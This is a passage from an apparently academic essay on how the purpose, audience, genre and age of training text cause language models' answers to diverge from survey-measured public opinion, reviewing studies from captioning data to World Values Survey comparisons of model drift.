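A newer study directly changed the purpose of the writing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. They estimate that in LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captions from the web, only 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is relative to another and 0.1% contain a meaningful negation. People captioning a photograph of a dog don't usually mention which other animals are absent.

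They then paid people to write captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions. One group received the instructions used for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs. Another received instructions to include positions, numbers, negations, and events before or after the photograph. The table gives the number of captions out of 100 that contained each.

| | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
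|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Instructions asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The first group could evidently have written what the second group wrote, but had no reason to. COCO's instructions told people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. This is direct evidence that purpose can change what people write even when the kind of writer and the subject stay the same. But the evidence comes from descriptions of photographs, and purpose may affect opinions differently.

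Larger versions of CLIP trained on more captions were hardly better at judging positions or time. Adding captions translated from other languages made one version worse at three of the four skills, which Kamath and colleagues take as a sign that speakers of all languages omit the same things. Some commercial models from 2024 did well, particularly on positions, but their developers had not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether size or specially collected data explains their results.

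### Writing for an audience

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared people in company to actors who manage the impression they make. Online, writers often can't see who is reading. Alice Marwick and danah boyd argued in a 2011 study of Twitter users that people write for an audience they imagine, although their posts may reach friends, employers and relatives at once. A cautious writer leaves out whatever would cause trouble with any of them.

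Suppose a schoolteacher thinks some of her pupils' parents are too strict about religion. She tells her husband so. She asks colleagues more carefully, in a closed staff group, how they deal with such families. She wishes everyone a happy Easter on her public account, which the parents read. All three statements may be sincere, but a web crawler can reach only the Easter greeting, so a model trained on it learns nothing about her opinion of strict parents.

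People also revise what they have published. *Measuring relative opinion from location-based social media* (2020) mentions that users can edit or remove a post after publishing it. An opinion that its writer later regrets may therefore enter the corpus only if a crawler copies the post before the writer edits or removes it.

An audience can lead writers to exaggerate an opinion as well as to hide it. Members of a political forum may overstate their agreement because other members reward it, and a job applicant may praise teamwork on a professional network without caring much for it. The direction of the distortion depends on who the writer thinks is reading, so no single correction works for the whole web.

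### Posts that take a side

Someone who is furious about a new traffic rule has more reason to post than someone who finds it mildly sensible. Suppose 20% of people are strongly for the rule, 20% are strongly against it and 60% are in the middle, and that people with strong views post ten times as often as people in the middle. The middle then writes 13% of the posts, and each camp writes 43%. The average opinion in the posts is the same as among the people, but the posts are much more divided.

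*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares posts and survey answers from the same people. The researchers used American surveys from 2020 and early 2021 in which some respondents had given their Twitter names. They took 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns or vaccines from 1,129 of these people. Two of the researchers judged whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral without seeing the survey answers, and a third settled disagreements.

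The readers almost always identified people whom the survey classed as anti-Trump, pro-mask or pro-vaccine. But they found almost none of the people whom it classed as neutral on any of the four topics. On vaccines, the neutral group made up 44% of the Twitter users in the survey and included anyone who was only somewhat likely or somewhat unlikely to get vaccinated.

Joseph and colleagues sampled users evenly across opinions and levels of activity, yet readers could hardly identify the moderates from their tweets. This doesn't show that moderates post less, because the sample deliberately included their tweets. Some of the failure comes from the method, because the readers mostly used "neutral" for tweets with no sign of an opinion, and the comparison left out tweets about which a reader had no confidence. A model that learns from tweets alone would have much the same difficulty.

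Some tweets were misleading because people wrote them for reasons other than to state a position. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of these came from exhausted parents. Many of these parents still supported lockdowns as a health measure. Their tweets were honest accounts of their week, but a reader looking for policy opinions could easily have counted them as opposing lockdowns.

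Opinions that are already highly visible online may become more so. *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* (2020) warns that when people with a minority opinion become more visible, their opinion can seem more widely accepted than it is. It cites an argument that such misjudgments make some groups more willing to speak up.

A corpus of posts can nevertheless show when support for a view is growing, even if it gives the wrong level of support. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) found that Twitter users who expressed an opinion on the US presidential election leaned too far towards the Democrats. Part of this lean presumably reflects who uses Twitter. But for more than five months, changes in support among these users matched changes in the national polling average about ten days later.

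People post strong opinions disproportionately often, but this cannot explain why many models' answers vary too little. A model that reproduced a corpus full of strong opinions on both sides would give more divided answers than the population does. When a model instead puts nearly all its probability on one option, as text-davinci-003 did, the likelier causes are later training and the form of the question.

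### What each genre does to an opinion

Meena, the invented tailor in Surat, thinks a married son should live with his parents. Suppose most of her town agrees and most of its joint households are content. Novelists need conflict, so the joint households in their books quarrel. Newspapers cover a shared house when a dispute over it reaches court. Builders advertise two-room flats with pictures of a young couple alone in a new kitchen. On advice forums, daughters-in-law write about bad weeks, and strangers tell them to move out. People copy the Bible's line that a man shall leave his father and mother onto wedding pages, whatever the couple's plans. A model that averaged this text might favour separate homes, although hardly any of the writers meant to argue for them.

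The mix of genres can also change without any change in opinion. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) showed how much this matters in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, a study of a collection that many researchers had used to track cultural trends. They measured how far word frequencies differed between decades, from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common, and calculated how much each word contributed to the difference.

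Opening and closing parentheses contributed most to the difference between the collection's text from the 1950s and the 1980s. "Data", "model" and "percent" also became more common, and "Figure" with a capital letter, as in the label of a diagram, overtook "figure" during the 1960s. These changes reflected the growing share of scientific writing in the collection, most of which came from university libraries, rather than a change in how people spoke. Even the first version of the fiction section contained so much medical text that "patients" ranked thirteenth among the words that set the 1980s apart from the 1950s. The second version largely fixed this problem.

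A change in the mix of books can look like a change in attitudes. Suppose "God willing" occurs 50 times per million words in ordinary books and never in scientific ones. If scientific books grow from 10% to 40% of the collection, the phrase drops from 45 to 30 occurrences per million words. A researcher might report that faith had declined by a third, although the writers of ordinary books used the phrase as often as before.

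The collection also includes roughly one copy of each book, however many people read it, so one prolific novelist can affect word counts more than the public's main preoccupation does. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the improved fiction section, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War.

Pechenick and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on most existing claims based on Google Books. Researchers disagree about how much a change of genre can explain. Johan Bollen and colleagues had found a recent surge in phrases that mark distorted thinking. *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) attributes this surge to a growing share of fiction. In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions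 in historical language*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) accept that the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculate that the growth of fiction would have raised the total by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. Removing all the fiction hardly changed the trend.

That answers the objection about fiction well, but it doesn't rule out changes within the remaining books, such as a growing share of memoirs or self-help. However, Bollen and colleagues also compared the phrases with a baseline meant to capture changes in the collection.

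Keeping the genres in fixed proportions creates a different problem, because the corpus may then miss real changes in what the public likes to read. *Diachronic semantic change in language* notes this limitation of its own corpus, which balances genres in every decade. Conventions can also change within a genre. Morin and Acerbi (2017), in *Birth of the cool*, found that emotional language in English-language fiction had declined over two centuries. Novelists may have come to prefer a less emotional style without any change in how much their readers felt.

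### Whether models can tell genres apart

A model does not have to average all genres together. In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, the literary scholar Underwood argues that the immediate value of language models often lies in representing particular cultural practices, such as styles. He suggests training them to tie each statement to a date, a place of publication or a social position. The experiments by Andreas and by Trhlik and colleagues showed that models already make some such distinctions without labels.

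A model that distinguishes genres could learn that advice forums over-represent unhappy households, but this only helps if something in the question leads the model to use that information. A bare multiple-choice question looks more like a quiz than a forum post or a conversation at home, and the corpus contains few questionnaires completed by ordinary people. The model can therefore distinguish every genre and still have little evidence about how the writers would have answered a survey.

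### Surveys are performances too

Someone who defends text as evidence can object that survey answers also have an audience. In many countries, World Values Survey interviewers ask people face to face which groups they would not like to have as neighbours, and a person who would mind living next to someone of another race may not want to tell a stranger. Survey researchers call this socially desirable responding. It also affects answers about behaviour, as some respondents say they voted when official records show that they did not.

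The objection is right that neither text nor survey answers directly reveal private belief. Joseph and colleagues likewise conclude that neither should count as the best measure of opinion. Text may even reveal some attitudes that people keep out of their survey answers, which would fit Charlesworth and Cunningham's finding that word associations in text track implicit attitudes but not explicit ones.

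But the objection doesn't support the claim that a model mirrors a population's survey answers. If 95% of a town would tell an interviewer one thing and 66% of the town's writing supports it, a model that gives 66% has not matched the survey, whether or not people would answer sincerely. Even when answers are insincere, surveys have the advantage of asking everyone in the sample the same question, including people who would never have raised the subject, and counting each person according to a known rule.

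Researchers could best separate these effects by collecting several kinds of expression from the same people. They could recruit a few thousand adults at random and, with their consent, collect their public posts and private messages on twenty topics. Each person would also answer questions on those topics twice, once to an interviewer and once anonymously on a screen. If the posts differ from both sets of answers far more than those sets differ from each other, the purposes of public writing are a serious source of distortion. If the interview answers resemble the public posts while the anonymous answers resemble the private messages, the audience matters more than whether people are writing or answering a survey.

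Researchers could test whether a model corrects for these distortions or reproduces them by training it further on the public posts alone and then asking it the same questions. Joseph and colleagues showed that posts can be linked to survey answers, but only 14% of their respondents gave a Twitter name, and privacy rules prevented the team from releasing the survey data.

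## Text from many decades in one corpus

In 2012, Meena, the invented tailor in Surat, writes on her shop's website that a married son should live with his parents. By 2026 her son has married and moved out, and she has decided that this suits everyone. She never edits the page, so a crawler that visits it in 2026 saves an opinion she no longer holds. The developers can truthfully report a training cutoff of 2026, even though Meena wrote the sentence in 2012.

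### How old the text is

Few web pages carry a reliable date, so researchers have to estimate it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, which comes from a single Common Crawl scan of April 2019. They took a random sample of one million of its URLs and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library that has preserved web pages since 1996, first recorded each one. They estimate that 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019. The rest form a long tail, with a noticeable amount of text from ten to twenty years before the scan.

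The Archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses, and its dates apply to the address rather than the words. The text can be newer than its date if the owner later rewrote the page, or older if it was written before it was put at that address. C4 probably contains a lot of older text, because its largest source is Google's collection of patents, many of which began as paper documents. A patent from 1950 that went online in 2015 would count as text from 2015, as would a Victorian novel posted that year. The 92% therefore describes when pages appeared online, and some of their text is much older.

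In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared the dates of documents in several corpora, sampling 10,000 documents from each corpus they had to date using the Internet Archive. Most documents in RedPajama and in OSCAR, another web corpus, came from the five years before September 2023. C4 and others had a larger share from the early 2010s and before. Two corpora of academic papers, which come with publication dates, also contained a noticeable share from before the internet. The Internet Archive's records start in 1996, so they could not have identified text that old in the web corpora.

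### Old versions and the effective cutoff

Many pages also exist in several versions, and a corpus can contain all of them. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested which version a model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the model's perplexity on each month's versions. Perplexity is lower the better the model predicts a text. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

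Three groups of models trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020. The Pile's developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from that month and given it three times its normal weight. RedPajama's developers included a copy from March 2023, but the model trained on RedPajama best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training text for documents resembling the articles. In RedPajama, over 80% of the matching documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl scans, which include old pages and other websites' copies of Wikipedia. The developers' deduplication software missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. RefinedWeb, another corpus, excludes Wikipedia's own site, yet a model trained on it still fitted article versions from around January 2020 best.

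Deleting duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. When developers removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia from the Pile, older versions from web scans made up a larger share of what remained, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

These results concern the wording of encyclopedia articles rather than opinions, and heavily edited articles change much faster than most pages. But old opinions can gain weight in training in the same way. If forty websites reprint a newspaper column from 2009 and only one publishes a reply from 2022, the column may count up to forty times as much. A model can also have a different effective cutoff for each source, so no single date describes all of its knowledge.

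### How much web text changes from year to year

Old text would make little difference if people wrote much the same things every year. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted three pretraining corpora by the year in which Common Crawl saved each page, starting in 2013. They trained a separate small model on each year and tested it on all the others. If L(s, t) is the average penalty of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the cost of the mismatch is

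ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This drop in performance was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily with the gap. It was also larger when a model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. By one measure of meaning, the drift within a corpus could be as large as the difference between two corpora.

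Some of this drift is unrelated to what people think. The sharpest change came in 2017, when Common Crawl extended its coverage and the number of distinct hosts doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. Machine-generated text may also have added to the drift since late 2022. The years also record when pages were crawled, so a page that Common Crawl saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, as Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DatedGPT*. Old pages that appear in repeated crawls make the years look more alike than the new writing in them was. The drift could therefore overstate or understate the change in writing, and nobody has measured how much of it involves attitudes.

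### What blending does to an undated question

The table applies the mixture formula to two invented attitudes, assuming that 10% of the text is from 2000, 30% from 2010 and 60% from 2020.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | Blend | Year with that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text | 10% | 30% | 60% | | |
| Support for A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 2015 |
| Support for B | 80% | 40% | 40% | 44% | 2009 |

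The blend for A is 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 60%, and the blend for B is 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 40 = 44%. If support changed evenly between the dates shown, support for A was 60% in 2015, when support for B was 40%. Support for B was 44% in 2009, when support for A was 48%. No single year matches both blends.

The average date of the text is 0.1 × 2000 + 0.3 × 2010 + 0.6 × 2020 = 2015. A matches 2015 because any attitude that changes at a steady rate averages to its level on that date. A researcher who asked only about such attitudes would find that the model fits 2015 perfectly. B doesn't fit because it fell quickly before 2010 and then stopped changing.

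With only one question, some year will always fit, because an attitude that changes gradually passes through every level between its lowest and highest. Sometimes two years fit. If support for a third attitude rose from 20% to 60% and fell back to 20%, the blend would be 32%, its level in both 2003 and 2017. Showing that a model holds the opinions of 2015 therefore requires many questions, on attitudes that changed at different times.

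The blend in this example differs from the true 2015 figures by only 4 points, on one of the two attitudes, which is close to the margin of error of about 3 points in a survey of 1,000 people. The blend stays fairly close to the present because most of it is recent text. The same applies to C4. Even if support for some view were 40 points lower in the 8% of pages dated before 2011, those pages would lower overall support by only about 3 points. Old web pages are therefore a poor explanation for a large gap between a model's answer and recent opinion, unless most of the text on that topic is old.

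The wording of an undated question can suggest its period. If the wording is six times as common in text from 2000 as in text from 2020, and three times as common in text from 2010 as in text from 2020, the weights become about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. Predicted support for A then drops from 60% to 50%, and for B it rises from 44% to 51%. Survey researchers often keep a question's wording for decades to compare answers over time, and a model may treat such a question as an old text.

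### Asking a modern model to write from the past

If wording can change how much each period influences a model's answers, a researcher might hope to make the model draw on one period alone. Varnum, Baumard, Atari and colleagues (2024) express a similar hope for psychology in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools for behavioral science*. Psychologists cannot interview Victorians, but they could put questions to a model trained on Victorian writing.

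Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested the easiest approach, which is to tell a modern model the date and show it examples. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. Since people are poor at dating short passages, they trained a program to date both the real passages and GPT-4o's. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's. The divergence between the two sets of estimates, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 0.310 when GPT-4o saw one example and 0.350 when it saw twenty.

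Further training on examples from the period worked better. After about 2,000 examples, a smaller version of GPT-4o produced text whose estimated dates differed from the real ones by only 0.002. The researchers then chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War, when Alsace was part of Germany and doctors often blamed a fungus for beriberi, which is caused by a vitamin deficiency. They repeatedly trained the smaller model on most of these passages and tested it on the rest. Experts saw a real passage beside three written by models and tried to pick the real one. They chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the retrained model's passage 30% of the time. They would have picked the two equally often if they couldn't tell them apart.

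An earlier version of this test shows why historical attitudes are hard to check. Three experts read passages one at a time and judged whether someone could have written them in 1914. They found the task difficult and agreed only moderately, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of that time should sound. Polling organisations didn't run regular national opinion polls until the 1930s, so there are no survey answers from 1914 to check the experts' judgments against.

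### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can instead keep modern text out from the start. Underwood and colleagues did this in 2025 with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Its continuations diverged from real passages by just 0.006, though they made less sense than GPT-4o's.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model nearly ten times larger, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The model still blends more than two centuries of text, most of it from between 1800 and 1900. If nothing in a question points to a date, a sentence from 1820 counts as much as one from 1910. TypewriterLM's answers should therefore lean towards the nineteenth century, even if a user thinks of it as a person from 1913.

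Post-training can also introduce present-day influences, because developers usually use examples written by living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues used modern software to draft the example answers but rejected any answer containing words that weren't in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

Even so, the chat version had information about some later events, such as the foundation of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that started before 1913, whose later volumes passed the filter because it used the year a series began rather than the year of each volume. In a test of historical events, a lenient judge found that one chat version could recall 0.6% of those after 1913 and only 20.3% of the earlier ones, so the low rate of leakage partly reflects how little the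 model can recall about any period.

Researchers can use a list of later events to check whether any have leaked in, but no such list exists for later values. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test could have missed attitudes that leaked in from after 1913. They describe their model as reflecting one possible worldview of 1913.

### Modern and historical models compared

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares modern and historical models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Almost every reference answer comes from a text of the period, and each question includes a description of its source. One question asks how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the start of Western education in India. Its source is a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who argued that Indians had introduced it themselves before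 Macaulay wrote his famous minute on education. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 report for the colonial government, which gave Macaulay much of the credit. A model that had learned only "the view of the time" could not choose between these two answers.

Underwood and colleagues tested open models by comparing the probability of the real answer with the probabilities of wrong ones. The best model on this test was Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on text from before 1931. For passages that had to fit a particular form and social setting, it ranked the real answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a web-trained model of the same size. Each question had between three and seven wrong answers, so even 24.9% is not much better than guessing.

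In the other test, the models wrote their own answers and a modern model judged them. The ranking changed completely. On the writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while the chat version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9. The scale is set so that real answers from the period average 90.

These scores make part of the 2025 result out of date. GPT-4o's answers in *Chronologic* sounded 79 years too modern on average, but when GPT-6 Astra is asked for a passage from 1884, a dating program usually places the passage within four years of that date. The remaining errors are mostly exaggerations. Characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are too pious. This resembles the stereotyping that Ma and colleagues found when models played American music listeners.

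The descriptions do guide the models. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description with each question, its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. But most of the score remained, which suggests that much of it didn't depend on getting the social perspective right.

The two tests measure different things for a study of attitudes. Writing one convincing answer for a conduct book of 1910 shows that a model knows about the period, as a good result on a described-population probe does. But a researcher estimating how common an attitude was in the period's writing needs probabilities that match the frequencies in that writing. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested does this well enough to support such research.

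### Modern models as readers of old texts

Historians can also have a modern model rate what old texts say, without asking it to imitate anyone. The model's errors may change with the date of the text, which would make the ratings show a trend where none existed.

In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 quotations about the weather from chronicles, newspapers and other records, mostly in German, dating from 1500 to 2000. The models rated the temperature each quotation described from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), and Creanga and Dinu compared the ratings with an index compiled by climate historians. In all six models, the error shifted towards warmth as the texts became more recent, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sixteenth-century texts 0.33 points too cold on average and texts from 1900 to 1949 about 1.01 points too warm,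 so its ratings show about 1.3 points more warming between those periods than the historians' index does.

On twentieth-century texts, Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the index, about the same as those of a simple word-counting method, but their average error was almost twice as large. The usual check, which looks only at correlation, would not have revealed the larger error.

Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models default to a warm, present-day world regardless of the text. To test this, they removed years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations and repeated the experiment with four of the models. The trend hardly changed, so it was not simply a response to the dates.

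The results only partly fit the suspicion that the models assumed present-day warmth everywhere. That assumption should have made them rate the sixteenth century too warm as well, but all six rated it too cold. Their errors also moved back towards cold after 1950, when the assumption would have been most accurate. Spelling still indicates a text's age after the dates are removed, and words for frost or mild weather may have changed meaning. The older half of the sample, unlike the twentieth-century part, was also balanced between cold, neutral and warm months. Gemini's trend persisted, however, when Creanga and Dinu looked only at cold months.

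The effect is also small compared with the models' other errors, since the date of the text accounts for only 1% to 5% of the variation in error. It would barely affect a single reading, but it would distort a comparison of averages across centuries, because averaging partly cancels the other errors and leaves the trend. Nobody has shown the same pattern for readings of attitudes. A researcher who wants to chart, say, approval of divorce from old letters could check for it by having historians rate a sample from each century.

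### Whose past survives in print

Even a perfect model of a period's writing would describe only the people whose writing libraries kept. Varnum and colleagues, quoted by Underwood and colleagues, hope to recover the "collective mentality of the historical people whose writings were used to build them". Read strictly, the phrase covers only writers. It is much less plausible that a model could recover what Victorians in general thought, because many of them never wrote anything that a library would keep.

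Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that *Chronologic* has this limit. They looked for neglected perspectives in sources such as books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. But they say that published writing over-represents elite experience, and that testing a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different benchmark.

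Adding such voices to a training corpus is harder than adding them to a test, because the corpus needs billions of words. In TypewriterLM's corpus, 97.7% of the text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books, a figure that doesn't account for the mix of genres libraries collect. The corpus also includes trials from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where a clerk wrote down what servants, shopkeepers and thieves said in evidence. These trials make up 0.07% of the text, and debates in the British Parliament make up about five times as much.

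## Attitudes held at the training cutoff

Old text leaves a model's answers behind public opinion on the day its training ends. The gap can then grow for as long as people use the model, because its parameters stay fixed while the public changes its mind. Suppose support for some view rises by b percentage points a year, the text about it was m years old on average at the training cutoff, and people still use the model u years later. If the model's answers follow the blend of its text, they fall short of current opinion by about

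b × (m + u)

If b is 1, m is 5 and u is 2, the gap is 7 points, and only 2 of them arose after the cutoff. The formula assumes steady change.

A later cutoff may narrow the gap between the training text and the present by less than the cutoff moves. For example, a corpus might end in 2024 and have an average date of 2018. If developers add a tenth as much text again, all from 2025, the cutoff moves forward by a year but the average date moves forward by less than eight months.

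### Value lock

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "value lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Social movements deliberately change how people talk about a subject, and norms change with the language. A model trained before the change keeps the older usage, and products built on it reinforce older, less inclusive views. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. They also noted that a movement with little press coverage may barely appear in the training text.

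The argument claims that models' answers keep the attitudes of an earlier time, and that people rely on those answers enough to slow down changes that would otherwise happen. A model could be badly out of date without slowing anything, for example if its users ignored its opinions. The studies below test only the first claim.

Developers now replace their models much more often than they did in 2021, which weakens the point about cost. But each new training corpus still contains most of the old text, and earlier models generate a growing share of web pages, which can carry older attitudes into later training.

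The attitudes a model keeps from its training period can also be more inclusive than the public's. Many models lean towards self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality, which puts them on the more liberal side of local opinion in much of the world. If a country becomes more traditional after the cutoff, a fixed model would keep the earlier, more liberal attitudes.

### The current year in a base model

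Value lock would be easiest to study if each model had a single date, because one could then look up what people thought at that time. Verb tense gives one such date. A model should predict "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2040 there". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put every year from 1950 to 2050 into this phrase and recorded the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together were more probable than "was" and "were".

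In 13 base models, the year estimated from a model's verbs differed from its training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The effective cutoff, the date of the Wikipedia versions that a model predicts best, differed by 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ends in December 2023, the verbs indicate 2022 and the Wikipedia test indicates May 2019.

A language model can use verb tenses that are nearly up to date while expressing much older attitudes. One likely reason is that people write much less about a year before it arrives than during or after it. Most sentences about 2022 therefore come from 2022 or later, and the model learns which tense to use for that year from the newest of them. A question about divorce that mentions no date has no such link to recent text, so the model's answer can draw on every year in the corpus.

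A base model gives yet another date when asked for the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as the opening of a story about the current year that breaks off after "The year is". The base versions of OLMo2, whose training text ends in December 2023, gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After the first step of post-training, the models gave 2023 for all ten prompts, which was also the most common year in the post-training examples.

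Changing the year a model states is also easier than changing the year its verbs imply. When a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) gave a different current year, the models stated that year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but their verbs switched tense at the right year for only 1.7%. Further training on examples with shifted dates moved the tense switch to the target year in only one of eight models.

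The experiment measured dates, not attitudes, so it can't show whether attitudes behave like the verbs or like the stated year. But it gives a reason to doubt that telling a chatbot today's date will update anything beyond the date.

### Forty countries over two decades

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models follow changing attitudes. It uses World Values Survey data from about 1999 to 2023 for 40 countries, each of which took part in at least three waves. It reduces ten survey indicators, such as national pride and the qualities people want children to learn, to the two axes Tao and colleagues used (traditional to secular, and survival to self-expression). On its scale, which differs from Tao and colleagues', countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

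Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to state what share of people would choose each answer to a question. One prompt asked about "a population of adults", another named a country, and the third named a country and the year of one of its surveys. They repeated every question ten times and averaged the results.

When the country wasn't named, the models' answers were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from that country's most recent survey. Naming it reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. The worst errors were mostly in East and Southeast Asia, including Japan and South Korea. Japanese and Korean are well represented online, so a shortage of text doesn't explain all of the errors.

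Adding the year of the latest survey hardly changed the distance for any model. Gemini's went from 0.153 to 0.151, for instance, and Claude's from 0.177 to 0.182. A large change was perhaps unlikely, because a question in the present tense already points to recent years. But if a model's undated answer were several years out of date, naming the right year should have improved it.

Daryani and colleagues then checked which of a country's survey waves each model's undated answer matched best, leaving out four countries that had barely changed. Averaged over the other 36, every model was closest to the most recent wave, and the fit got steadily worse for older waves. But for many individual countries, an earlier wave was closest. The lag in the table is the number of years between a country's latest wave and the one closest to the model's undated answer, averaged over the 36 countries. The last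 column gives the median share of the real movement that appeared in the model's dated answers for the ten countries that moved in a clear direction, such as Germany, Turkey and Brazil.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Latest survey is closest | Lag in years | Share of real movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% of countries | 7.0 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
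| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | about 57% | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | about 57% | 4.7 | 0.68 |

The models usually moved countries' values in roughly the right direction. The angle between the model's movement and the real one was below 90° for 83% to 92% of the countries, and below 45° for 50% to 69%. But most countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could do well by moving all of them that way.

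To test whether the models also captured when each country changed, Daryani and colleagues compared each change in a country between two surveys with the model's change for the same years. They then shuffled the model's changes among the periods, which should worsen the match if the model had the timing right. Shuffling worsened the match for Gemini in every version of the test and for Qwen in none. The test is weak because most countries had only two changes to shuffle. Among the 14 countries with three, Claude and GPT also matched better in the correct order.

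Six countries had reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120° at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Seven of the 24 cases met the first criterion, and only four met both. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

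In the four countries that had barely changed, by contrast, the models overstated the change. The median real change was 0.097 units, while the models' medians ranged from 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the models partly apply a general pattern of modernisation to every country.

### What a lag of seven years means

The measure doesn't show that Claude describes countries as they were seven years before their latest survey, because an error can make a model look out of date but can't make it look ahead of its time. Suppose a country scored 0 in 2000, 0.1 in 2009 and 0.2 in 2018. A model that places it 0.18 too low, at 0.02, is closest to the 2000 survey and gets a lag of 18 years. If the model places a second country with the same history 0.18 too high, at 0.38, it is closest to the 2018 survey and gets a lag of 0. The average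 lag is nine years, even though the two errors cancel out.

The lag is also less striking when compared with random guessing. A random pick from a country's surveys would be the latest one a third of the time for countries with three surveys and a quarter of the time for those with four. Claude's 36% is hardly better. A random pick would be 1 wave behind on average for countries with three surveys and 1.5 waves behind for those with four. Claude was 0.97 waves behind, and the other models were between 0.67 and 0.89 behind. For Claude in particular, these figures fit a model with only a weak link to any one wave about as well as they fit one that matches an earlier period.

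The direction of the errors is the strongest evidence against a simple delay. A model that described countries as they used to be should place most of them too close to the traditional and survival ends of the map. Qwen placed countries further towards both secular and self-expression values than their latest surveys did, yet it was still assigned an average lag of 4.7 years. Claude and GPT placed them too far towards tradition on one axis and self-expression on the other, so reading their errors as dates would put each model behind the public on religion and ahead of it on tolerance.

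The finding that the models understate change is more secure, because comparing two answers from the same model removes any constant error. But the size of the understatement depends on which countries are included. Across all 36 countries whose attitudes changed, Gemini showed a median of 0.82 of the real change and Qwen 0.90, and neither figure was clearly below 1.

### The same question in two different years

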